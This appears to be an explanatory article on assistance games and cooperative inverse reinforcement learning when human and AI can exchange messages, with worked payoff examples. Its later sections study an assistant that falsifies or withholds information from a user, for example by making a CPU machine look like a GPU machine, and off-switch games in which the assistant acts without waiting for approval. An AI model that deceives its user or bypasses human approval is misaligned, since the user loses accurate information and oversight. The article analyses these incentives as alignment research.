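# Assistance games in which human and AI communicate in natural language

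## What an assistance game is

An assistance game is a mathematical model of one party helping another without knowing exactly what the other wants. Its two players, a human and an AI assistant (often a robot in the literature), receive the same reward. Only the human knows what earns that reward, so the assistant has to infer it from what the human does while also being useful. Researchers use the model to study how an assistant should act when a request doesn't fully specify the goal, and how a person should act towards such an assistant.

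Everyday requests often leave the goal open. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, gave an example on the podcast TalkRL. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong. But all three pies have the same crust, so the robot can make the crust now, ask Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. A system that has to settle the goal before it starts to act cannot represent this plan.

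### The pieces of the game

The standard definition comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, usually shortened to CIRL. A game consists of:

- a set of states of the world, such as what is on the counter and what is in the oven;
- two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the assistant, with a rule giving the probability of each next state once both have acted;
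- a set of possible goals, written Θ, of which one, θ, is the true one;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which turns a state, the human's action, the assistant's action and the goal into a number;
- a prior, meaning a probability distribution over starting states and goals, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The starting state and θ are drawn at random from the prior. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, receive the same reward, and see what the other did. The goal stays the same throughout.

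Because both players share the same reward, they have no conflict of interest. Economists study a related problem, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee who has desires of his own. In CIRL, the difficulty comes entirely from the assistant not knowing θ. The reward includes no bonus for teaching or learning, so the human teaches and the assistant learns only because doing so increases their shared reward. This simplicity depends on a strong assumption that the human knows θ, so the basic model does not cover an Alice who has not decided on the filling.

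The order of moves varies between papers. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, use one of the simplest forms, in which the human sees θ and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the reward. The human's actions both earn reward directly and give the assistant its only evidence about θ.

Before the term "assistance game" existed, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues modelled assistance as a decision problem in which the user's goal is the hidden part of the state. The later journal version, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), called this a hidden-goal Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a problem in which one decision-maker repeatedly sees the state, picks an action and collects a reward. The goal came from a finite set, such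 as the dishes a person might cook or the folders a computer user might be looking for. In one test case, the assistant watched someone click through a directory tree, estimated the destination and offered shortcuts. The model represented the person as a fixed rule giving the probability of each action for each state and goal. The person's choices under this rule could be poor, but they could not change because an assistant was watching.

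Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player in the game in response to two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning to build assistants. Inverse reinforcement learning methods observe someone's behaviour, assume it is close to optimal, and infer the reward function behind it. The first problem is that a robot that adopts this reward function as its own might watch a person make coffee every morning and then try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot fetch coffee for the person instead. The second, deeper problem is that someone who makes coffee efficiently isn't teaching the robot very well. A good teacher would slow down, show where the spare beans are, and explain what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long, but methods that assume efficient behaviour can't account for these actions.

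### Teaching at a small cost

A game from the same paper, simplified here to two possible goals, shows why teaching can be useful. The players make paperclips and staples. To the human, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She moves first and can make two items. The assistant then works alone and makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is either 0.49, so that she values the two almost equally, or 0.1, so that she mostly wants staples, and that the assistant initially considers both values of θ equally likely.

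| Player | Output | Reward if θ = 0.49 | Reward if θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 staples | 1.02 | 1.80 |
| Human | 1 of each | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human | 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Assistant | 90 staples | 45.9 | 81.0 |
| Assistant | 50 of each | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Assistant | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 9.0 |

A human who behaves as if she were alone makes two staples under either goal, since that is her best row in both columns. The assistant therefore learns nothing about θ from her choice. With the two goals still equally likely, 90 staples are worth 63.45 on average and the mixed batch 50, so the assistant makes 90 staples. The pair earns 64.86 on average over the two goals.

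If the human instead makes one of each when θ is 0.49 and two staples when θ is 0.1, she gives up 0.02 in the first case. If the assistant understands this signal, it makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, whereas the staples would have been worth 45.9. The average rises to 66.90, only 0.01 less than if the assistant could see θ. The signal is worth the sacrifice because the assistant produces so much more than the human does; its output would have to shrink about two-hundredfold before this stopped being true. In the original game, θ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A human acting as if alone makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, but in the best solution she does so for every θ from 41/92 to 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

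Taking the hint is a matter of Bayes' rule. The assistant holds a belief b(θ), a probability for each goal, and after seeing the human do a it moves to

b′(θ) = P(a | θ) b(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) b(θ′),

where the sum runs over all the goals θ′. The term P(a | θ) is the human model, the assistant's assumption about how likely a person with goal θ is to do a. Say the assistant expects people to be sensible but a little erratic. With θ = 0.49 the three options are nearly as good as each other, so it expects two staples 40% of the time, one of each 33% and two paperclips 27%. With θ = 0.1 it expects two staples 98% of the time and each of the others 1%. When it then sees one of each, its belief in θ = 0.49 goes from 0.5 to 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.01), or about 0.97. The mixed batch becomes the better choice once that belief passes 0.88, so the lesson works, even though this assistant never considered that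 the human might be teaching.

An assistant that assumed the human behaved flawlessly would be harder to teach. Under that assumption, choosing one of each has probability zero for both goals, so Bayes' rule gives no answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found something similar in a simulation where the human steers a robot around a grid and the robot then continues by itself. The robot did best when it assumed the human was moderately noisy. If it assumed pure randomness, it learned nothing from the route, and if it assumed perfection, too many goals would lead to the same route. They also compared two ways of demonstrating, over 500 random reward functions. The "expert" went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, while the teacher also visited the other good area. The robot did significantly better after the teacher's demonstration. However, both humans were programs, and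 the teacher's program took account of how the robot would learn, so ordinary users may gain less by teaching.

A human can sometimes teach a robot her goal without getting in the way of the task. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who have stacked two blocks and will add one more each, the human first. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A human who ignores the robot always starts at the side for the first shape, and does so half the time for the second. Suppose the robot expects this kind of human and gives the side-only shape a prior of 1/4, but that is the shape she wants. When she places her block at the side, the robot's belief in that shape rises only to 0.4, so it puts its own block on top and spoils the structure. If she starts on top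 instead, her own block spoils it. For any prior below 1/3, she cannot get the shape she wants. This problem goes away if the robot expects her to choose her move with its reaction in mind. She would then start on top when she wants the mixed shape, which can still be completed from there, and at the side only when she wants the side-only shape. The robot can therefore identify either goal from a single move.

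### Optimal pairs and best responses

The solution in which the human hints and the assistant understands is an optimal policy pair because it earns the highest expected reward of any combination of a human policy and an assistant policy. A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against the other player's policy, taken as given. Both players can be best-responding without forming an optimal pair. Suppose the assistant makes 90 staples whatever it sees, and the human acts as if alone. She cannot gain by hinting, because the assistant ignores hints and she would lose 0.02. The assistant cannot gain by looking for hints, because her actions never give any. Since neither can do better by changing policy alone, their expected reward stays at 64.86.

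To reach the optimal pair of policies, the players would have to agree on them before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program the human's policy. In practice, most researchers therefore fix a model of the human, taken from data or from an assumption about rationality, and look for the assistant's best response to it. How well that response works with real people depends on how well the model fits them.

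Fixing the human's behaviour also changes the kind of problem the assistant faces. Once she follows a known rule, her actions become part of the environment, though they depend on θ, and the assistant is the only decision-maker left. It can't see her goal, which is a part of the state that never changes, but it observes her actions, which give evidence about that goal. The problem is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Fern and colleagues built their model this way from the start, and Shah and colleagues proved the equivalence for assistance games in general in 2020. The modeller can still make a fixed human behave like a teacher, but that human no longer has reasons of her own to change her behaviour when the assistant changes.

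Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a second way to reduce the game to a POMDP, without fixing either player's policy in advance. They imagine a coordinator that sees everything public and, at each step, gives the human a rule of the form "if your goal is this, do that" and gives the assistant an action. The coordinator does not know θ, so it too faces a POMDP, and its best plan is an optimal policy pair. The assistant can therefore act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering the whole history of play. POMDPs are still hard to solve, and the coordinator's version has a very large set of actions.

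### Learning and acting in one policy

Chatbot developers have mostly used a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start from a language model trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of good responses. People then rate or compare the model's responses, and the developers fit a reward function to those judgements and train the model further to produce responses that score well. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) object in *AssistanceZero* that people can be fooled into approving of unhelpful responses, which rewards deception, and that training a model to give single replies that rate highly discourages it from asking what the user meant. In the formal model of an assistance game, approval is only evidence about the reward, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling the human. In practice, an assistant that treats approval as more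 reliable evidence than it is could still go wrong in much the same way.

Shah and colleagues' 2020 paper compares assistance games with a broader class of designs, which they call reward learning, where one module works out what people want and another carries it out. In an assistance game a single policy does both, and Shah explained on TalkRL that this is where the benefit comes from. The plan for Alice's pie includes ordinary actions (make the crust, add the filling) and an action meant to learn θ (ask Alice). Starting on the crust makes sense only because the robot expects to know more later. With two separate modules, the planning module cannot plan around what the other will learn. The advantage depends on mixing learning and acting over time. Shah and colleagues showed that assistance is equivalent to reward learning if all the communication comes before all the action. The paperclip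 game has that two-phase form, so it illustrates teaching well but does not illustrate the pie problem.

Shah also distinguishes how developers train a system from how it behaves. Developers could in principle use human feedback to train a model that behaves like the assistant in an assistance game, so RLHF and assistance games are not strict alternatives.

The early games had little for an assistant to misunderstand. Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier studies had about ten possible goals or fewer, small grid worlds, and tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones. In their own study, set in the video game Minecraft, the goal is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible buildings, but the human still shows it by moving about and by placing and breaking blocks. The human has three actions in the paperclip game, and in the grid experiment she can move in four directions or stand still. Fern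 and colleagues left a small opening for communication by letting the effect of an action depend on the goal, so that a simple signal from the user could count as a change in the state. None of these humans could say that she wants cherry, but less sweet than last time, and only if the cherries are fresh, because the games had no action for saying it. A list of ten goals was also unlikely to include such a specific request.

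## What a channel for messages changes

A modeller can let Alice speak by giving her a set of messages, M, and making each of her actions a pair (a, m) of a physical action and a message. The assistant observes m in addition to what it already observed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines the extended game this way and changes nothing else. The message does not change the state of the world or enter the reward, so it matters only through its effect on what the assistant does next.

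The assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule as before, but uses P(a, m | θ) instead of P(a | θ). The human's policy now includes a code, a rule that fixes the message she sends for each goal. If the code uses one message for several goals, the assistant learns from that message only that θ is one of them.

Suppose that every goal has its own message, both players know the code, and the human speaks before anyone acts. After one message, the assistant is certain of θ. Both players in CIRL already see the state, so they now face an ordinary Markov decision process with a known reward. In the paperclip game, a human with θ = 0.49 can announce her θ and still make her two staples, and the assistant then makes 50 of each item. The pair earns 66.91 on average.

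Hinting earned almost as much because there were only two goals, and a hint could separate them. But a human with three options can distinguish at most three goals with one action, and the Minecraft study had more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Picking out one of 10⁴⁰⁰ buildings takes about 1,330 bits, which would fit in a 170-character text message. People can't name such a goal this way because both sides would need the same numbered list of buildings, not because the message would be too long.

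### Why people can't simply name the goal

Speaking takes effort, and a costless channel ignores this. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include the effort in the game. In their conversational assistance game, the state contains the conversation so far, the players take turns, and each turn is either a message or an action in the world. The shared reward is

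R = G(s, θ) − C(aᴴ, aᴿ).

Here G measures how well the final state serves the goal, and the players receive it once, at the end. C is the cost to the user of reading questions, writing answers or receiving the wrong kind of help. The user can set these costs, and the assistant knows them.

How much effort a message is worth depends on what the assistant would understand without it. If the assistant understands hints, a message saves the human with θ = 0.49 only the 0.02 she loses by hinting, so she should keep quiet if the effort of speaking lowers her reward by more than that. If the assistant ignores hints and would otherwise make 90 staples, a message raises the value of its output to her from 45.9 to 50, so she should speak if the effort lowers her reward by less than 4.1.

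A message also can't contain more than the speaker knows. The parameter θ fixes the reward in every state, including states that Alice has never thought about. She may know that she wants cherry pie but have no view yet on what the robot should do if the shop has only tinned cherries. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make goals easier to state by writing them as sentences, but still assume that the user's opening request does not reveal the whole goal. Even when the assistant knows the sentence, it still has to find an outcome that fits it well, because G can take intermediate values.

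Finally, the two sides must attach the same meaning to the message. In the block game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the robot could interpret the human's move correctly only if it was right about her policy. With physical actions, the assistant can start from the reward, because someone who wants staples will tend to make staples. But a message that affects the reward only through the assistant's response is different. Until that response is specified, every message is equally good for every goal, and P(m | θ) could be anything.

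Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a pair that must build a common language from scratch. They repeat the one-action, one-response game for T rounds, and the human's goal can change from round to round. The assistant sees the human's actions and the resulting rewards, and gradually learns how to respond to each action. The benchmark is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. With the general algorithms, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall from this benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the players start with a shared table that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, it grows roughly as T^(1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates give 1,000 and 100 after 10,000 rounds. An agreed code therefore helps considerably, even when the players could learn one. However, the guarantee holds only if both players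 follow the prescribed algorithms, which ordinary users won't do.

### Cheap talk and invented codes

Economists call messages of this kind cheap talk. In the definition used in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), each player learns some private information, sends a message that everyone sees, and then acts. The rewards depend on the actions and the private information, but not on the messages. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the assistance game in similar terms, with the human as sender and the robot as receiver. Because the two share a reward, the human has no reason to mislead the robot.

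A shared reward still doesn't guarantee that the players will communicate. In Garrido-Merchán's smallest example, a sender sees whether the world is in state A or state B, each with probability one half, and a receiver has to choose the matching action. Both earn 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Without a channel, the receiver guesses, and they earn 0.5 on average. With two symbols, they can earn 1 by using the first for A and the second for B, or the other way round. But if the sender uses one of these codes and the receiver uses the other, the receiver will choose the wrong action every time.

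The same game also has a worse equilibrium, in which the sender picks symbols at random and the receiver ignores them. Neither can improve the result by changing strategy alone, because random symbols carry no information and carefully chosen ones have no effect if ignored, so they stay at 0.5. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. It resembles the paperclip pair in which the human never hints and the assistant never looks for hints.

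Garrido-Merchán notes that when two programs trained to talk to each other leave the channel unused, they may have learned correctly but settled in the babbling equilibrium, in which case a larger channel won't help. A rise in reward doesn't prove that the programs have developed a code, since they may have coordinated in some other way. Researchers therefore check separately whether the messages vary with what the sender knows and whether the receiver's actions vary with the messages.

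Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, show what happens when an invented code meets a new partner. In their toy game, a speaker sees a pet, either a cat or a dog, and a listener on the other side of a barrier has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. The speaker can switch a light bulb on or leave it off, which is free. She can also pay 5 to remove the barrier so that the listener sees the pet for himself, or leave the game and take 1. The listener can decline to guess and take 0.5. The speaker's prospects depend on whom she has been paired with:

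| The speaker's choice | Listener with the same code | Listener with the opposite code | Listener with no code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with the light | +10 | −10 | +0.5 |
| Remove the barrier | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Leave the game | +1 | +1 | +1 |

In the last column, a listener who can't interpret the light would earn 0 on average by guessing, so he takes the 0.5.

Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents separately by self-play, the usual method, in which each pair learns only by playing together. Every pair learned to signal with the light and earned 10. When the researchers matched speakers with listeners from other runs, about half of the new pairs earned 10 and the rest lost 10, because some runs had settled on "on means dog" and others on "on means cat". A speaker paired with a random listener from this population can expect about 0, less than she would get by leaving the game.

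Their own method, off-belief learning, makes each agent interpret its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, but expect the partner to play sensibly from then on. A random speaker would switch on the light equally often for cats and dogs, so the listener learns nothing from the light. If the speaker removes the barrier, he sees the pet whatever her reasons were. The speaker can work this out, so she removes the barrier despite the penalty of 5, and the agents earn 5 together whether they come from the same training run or different ones. Hu and colleagues call such information grounded because it does not depend on any assumption about the partner's policy.

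The same researchers tested their agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. A hint that a card is green is grounded information, because the rules require hints to be true. If a team agrees to mention a colour only when the card is safe to play, "green" also has a second meaning that an outsider would miss. Agents trained with an earlier method that blocks some arbitrary codes scored 24.1 out of 25 when playing with themselves, but 8.6 with a program trained on records of human games to imitate human players. The grounded agents scored 20.9 with themselves and 13.6 with this program. Hu and colleagues then repeated their procedure, so that each new generation interpreted hints as coming from the generation before it. After three repeats, the scores were 24.1 and 16.8. Conventions are therefore useful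 with human-like partners too, provided that they build on something the partner already does. These scores are only indirect evidence about people, because the agents played with a program that imitates humans.

### What an existing language supplies

English is also a convention. Nothing about the sound of "cat" ties it to cats, and no rule stops a speaker from saying "cat" when she sees a dog. It differs from the light-bulb code because the players learned it before the game, from a population that includes their future partners. If the speaker could call out "cat" or "dog", two strangers who both spoke English would earn 10 on their first attempt, without paying for the barrier. Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude this solution by studying a problem in which the players cannot coordinate on labels.

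A language fixes much of P(m | θ) in advance, whereas cheap talk alone leaves it open. This gives the assistant a reason to listen and the human a reason to choose her words with care, so the pair doesn't have to escape from babbling by trial and error. Language can also describe goals that no modeller has listed. "A two-storey brick house with its door facing the river" rules out nearly all of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible buildings, though more than one still fits, and nobody needs a numbered list of them to understand it.

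Speakers and listeners rarely match perfectly in how they understand words. Suppose the listener in the toy game understands the word correctly with probability p and otherwise guesses the wrong animal. Speaking then earns 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, on average. This exceeds the 5 from removing the barrier only when p is above 0.75. With 90% understanding, speaking earns 8, but with 70% it earns 4, so removing the barrier is better. The larger the penalty for a misunderstanding, the more reliable the shared meaning has to be before speaking is the better choice.

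Language models learn from text that people wrote, so an assistant built on one starts with much of the convention. It may still misread a particular user. An assistant with no record of last time can't tell how sweet "less sweet than last time" is, and a listener often has to consider why the speaker chose one phrase over another. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allow for some mismatch in their experiments by giving the assistant a model of the user that differs from the program playing the user.

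### Hiding information to learn a preference

In the games so far, nothing was hidden except the human's private knowledge. Emmons and colleagues study games in which each player may see only part of the world, and ask whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goal would ever have a reason to keep information from her. They call an assistant's action observation-interfering if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if adding noise to the first could reproduce the second.

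In one example, a user runs jobs on a shared cluster of computers. She chooses between two machines now, and the assistant will have to choose one for her later. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether its processor is made by AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference. Suppose both of today's machines are CPU machines. If the assistant shows them as they are, the user picks her favourite brand, and the assistant learns only her brand preference. If it makes one of them look like a GPU machine, her choice reveals whether she prefers GPUs or CPUs, which the assistant needs to know for its later choice. When the user simply picks the machine she likes best, the false display is the assistant's best response, even though she may end up with the wrong brand today.

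The assistant could ask her instead, which would be reasonable for a single decision. But Emmons and colleagues have in mind an assistant that makes many decisions, and constant questions would burden her.

The pair could also do equally well without the false display if the user treated her unimportant choice as a code. She might pick machine 1 to indicate that she prefers GPUs and machine 2 for CPUs. But she and the assistant would have to agree on this beforehand, and she would have to disregard which machine she actually wants. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. They describe a human as acting naively if she takes the best immediate reward whenever her choice has no effect on what happens next in the world. They prove that in some games, no optimal policy pair combines a human who acts naively with an assistant that never interferes. This remains true even if the assistant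 can send the human any message it likes, because the human has the information that the assistant lacks.

A channel from the human to the assistant solves this problem. She tells the assistant that she prefers GPUs and then picks the brand she likes, so the assistant no longer learns anything by disguising a machine. The theorem assumes free channels in both directions, each with enough messages to convey everything its sender has observed. There is then always an optimal pair of policies in which the human acts naively and takes the assistant to be honest, and the assistant never interferes. The theorem does not rule out other optimal pairs with interference, or show which policy a training method will find. Emmons and colleagues expect people and assistants to misunderstand each other sometimes, and think interference is still a practical concern for assistants that can send text messages.

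The assistant's private information gives it another incentive to withhold information, which the human cannot remove by speaking. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for GPUs. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software but has no way to tell her directly, so its best policy is to leave the incompatible ones off the list. This deletes information, but a user who knows the policy can infer that the versions still listed are compatible. If the assistant can send messages to the user, it doesn't need to delete anything, because it can show the full list and explain which versions will work.

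Emmons and colleagues measured this incentive in a simulated game with five products. Each product's value was the sum of a number the human could see and a number the assistant might see, and the assistant could hide products before the human chose one. When the assistant saw none of its numbers, hiding any product lowered the reward. As it saw more of them, hiding more products raised the reward, until this discarded too much of what the human knew.

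Human error gives the assistant another reason to withhold information, even if neither player knows anything that the other doesn't. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual would tell her the exact values, while a short summary would tell her only which setting is better, so she would value that setting at the average, 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that she picks each option with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value, which makes errors more likely when the options seem close in value. With the summary, she picks the better setting 98% of the time and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she picks correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost always when it is 7, and she earns 3.86 on average, so the assistant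 should give her the summary. The gain is small and depends on the assumed pattern of errors, which the researchers did not test on people. A channel for messages would not remove this incentive, because neither player has any private information to report.

### Messages and the off switch

Messages can also change how often an assistant leaves a decision to the human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that can carry out an action immediately, switch itself off, or wait for the human to approve the action or switch it off. In an earlier version of this game, the human knew everything the assistant knew, and leaving the decision to a rational human never caused any loss. In the 2024 version, each player has information that the other lacks.

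In their File Deletion Game, a user wants to delete some files, and the assistant has obtained code for the job. Only the user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. Only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
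| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits, the user must decide without knowing the code type. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she switches the assistant off. On version 2.0, running the code is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she approves. Each version comes up half the time, so the pair earns (0 + 2)/2 = 1 on average.

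The best silent pair does better. The assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. The user again approves on version 2.0 and refuses on 1.0. They earn (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Waiting works as a signal, because a user who knows this policy can tell that the code is modern whenever the assistant consults her. The one remaining mistake is running legacy code on version 2.0, which has a payoff of −1.

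If the user can send one bit stating her version before anyone acts, the assistant knows both the version and the code type, so it can run the code in exactly the two cases where the payoff is positive. The pair's expected payoff is then (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The bit raises it by 1/4, which is the loss from the mistake that remained without the message, multiplied by the probability of that mistake.

A one-bit message from the assistant to the user would raise the average reward just as much. If the assistant states the code type and then waits, the user knows everything and approves in the same two cases, again for an average of 2. The assistant never needs to wait for the user's decision when she sends the message, but it can always wait when it sends the message itself. Garber and colleagues prove this in general for a sender with enough messages to convey everything it has observed. Reward alone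 gives a designer no reason to prefer either direction, even though the user makes the final decision every time only when the assistant is the sender.

Garber and colleagues also prove that adding messages never lowers the reward of the best policy pair, because the players can ignore the extra messages and use any pair of policies they could use before. However, an assistant that can say more doesn't always defer more. The game below, adapted from one of their proofs, is an example. The assistant sees which of three pieces of code it has, the user sees which of four machines she is on, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

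| User's machine | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If the assistant cannot send messages, its best policy is to wait every time. The user approves only on machine 4, and they earn 30/12 = 2.5. If the assistant has two messages, its best policy is to use one for code A and the other for code B, wait after sending either, and run code C without asking. The user approves A on machines 1 and 4, and B on machines 2 and 4. This earns (15 + 15 + 9)/12 = 3.25, while the best pair of policies in which the assistant always waits earns 38/12, or about 3.17. With three messages, the assistant can name each piece of code and wait every time, which earns 43/12, or about 3.58.

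So the assistant always waits when it has no messages, waits two-thirds of the time when it has two, and always waits when it has three. Two messages can't distinguish three pieces of code, so the assistant must either use the same message for two pieces or go ahead with one piece without the user's approval. Here, going ahead gives a slightly higher payoff. (The two options tie in Garber and colleagues' table, so the numbers for code C are changed here to break the tie.) Making codes A and B rarer and scaling up their payoffs can make the assistant with two messages wait as rarely as one likes.

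Restricting what the user can say may backfire too, by making the assistant consult her less. Garber and colleagues give an example with twenty equally likely cases. When the user can send one bit, the assistant waits for her in eight of the cases and the pair earns 1.3. Without the bit, it waits in four and switches itself off in the rest, and the pair earns 1.

These results all assume a single round of optimal play by a rational human, free communication, and a game that both players fully understand. Extra messages are guaranteed to do no harm only if both players adjust their policies to use them, or at least aren't misled by them. Garber and colleagues leave open how often their counterexamples resemble real situations. They also warn that the shared payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about, in which case a policy pair with a higher payoff and less waiting could be worse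 for her. Still, the counterexamples show that a designer can't assume an assistant will defer more just because it has a way to talk.

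## What can be computed

The games so far were small enough to solve by hand. Larger games need a computer, and the amount of computation depends mainly on what each player knows. The table lists four versions of the problem, starting with the easiest.

| Problem | Worst-case difficulty | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Both players know the goal and see the state (a Markov decision process) | P-complete | Time grows as a fixed power of the game's size, such as its square |
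| The assistant responds to a fixed human model (a POMDP) | PSPACE-complete for POMDPs in general | Memory grows as a fixed power of the size, but known methods can take exponential time |
| The best pair of policies in CIRL | Also a POMDP, with many more actions | As above, with more to try at each step |
| The best pair when both players have private observations | NEXP-complete | Even writing down a solution can take exponential time |

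A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. The last row applies to assistance games because, as Emmons and colleagues note, a game in which the human and the AI both have private observations is equivalent to a decentralised POMDP. In a decentralised POMDP, agents share a reward but each acts on its own partial view.

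*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that decentralised POMDPs are NEXP-complete with as few as two agents, a result first published in 2000. So no algorithm can solve all of them in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. For a problem of size 10, the square is 100, the exponential 2^10 is 1,024, and the double exponential 2^(2^10) has 309 digits.

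Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to fill a grid with patterned tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. In the game, each agent sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. They lose a point if they saw the same square and named different tiles, or saw neighbouring squares and named tiles that don't match. Neither knows which square the other saw, so they can be sure of losing no points only if both follow the same complete, correct tiling. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, picking the two squares takes only 40 coin flips, but each agent's policy is a table with over a million entries.

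If the agents could tell each other their squares before answering, they would only need to choose two tiles that match and would not have to solve the puzzle. More generally, if agents can share everything they have seen before they make each move, a planner can treat them as a single agent that sees only part of the state, so the problem becomes a POMDP. Messages can therefore lower the worst-case complexity from NEXP to PSPACE, provided that sending them carries no penalty, they can hold enough information and they mean the same thing to both agents.

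Restricting the game can also make it easier to solve. For example, *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) classifies games as NP-complete when the agents together see the whole state but neither can influence what happens to the other or what the other sees. This means that a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer.

### The coordinator's choices in CIRL

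CIRL is easier to solve because the human's only private information is the goal, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this in the reduction described earlier, where an imaginary coordinator gives the assistant an action and the human a rule. In a cooking game, the rule might be "add bread if you want a sandwich, and tomatoes if you want soup". After the human acts, the coordinator rules out every goal for which the rule prescribed a different action, and rescales the probabilities of the remaining goals so that they sum to one.

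The hidden state is a pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| possible hidden states. In a general decentralised POMDP, the coordinator would also have to track everything each player might have seen in private, and the number of these possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

However, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of goals. A rule assigns one of the human's actions to each goal, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| rules, and the coordinator can pair each one with any of the assistant's |Aᴿ| actions. With three human actions, four goals and four assistant actions, the coordinator has 3⁴ × 4 = 324 options at every step. With ten goals it has 236,196, and with twenty about 14 billion.

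Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid trying all these rules without losing the optimal solution. Their planner works backwards from the last step and builds up a list of plans for the assistant. A plan σ consists of an action to take now and, for each thing the human might do, a further plan to follow. Once the planner has fixed σ, it knows how the assistant will respond to each human action, so it can work out the human's best action for each goal separately:

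V_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max over aᴴ of E[V_σ(aᴴ)(s′, θ)].

Here γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and σ(aᴴ) is the plan the assistant follows after the human takes action aᴴ. Taking the maximum separately for each goal gives the best rule because, when the assistant's responses are fixed, the human's choice under one goal does not affect the reward under another. The table shows the saving for one state and one plan when the human has three actions.

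| Goals | Rules to try | Actions to compare, one goal at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 81 | 12 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 30 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 60 |

Malik and colleagues tested the method on a kitchen game in which the human and the robot each add one ingredient, or nothing, at every step, and earn a reward of 1 if they complete the recipe the human has in mind. With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, whereas the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

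Adding ingredients was much harder than adding recipes. With three ingredients, the old method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. One reason is that a plan still has a branch for every human action. With four assistant actions and three human actions, there are 4 plans for the last step, 4 × 4³ = 256 for the last two steps, and 4 × 256³, or about 67 million, for the last three. The planner can discard inferior plans as it goes, but if the human had 1,000 possible messages, there would be more than 10⁶⁰² plans for the last two steps. The new method can therefore handle many goals, but it isn't suited to a human who can say many different things.

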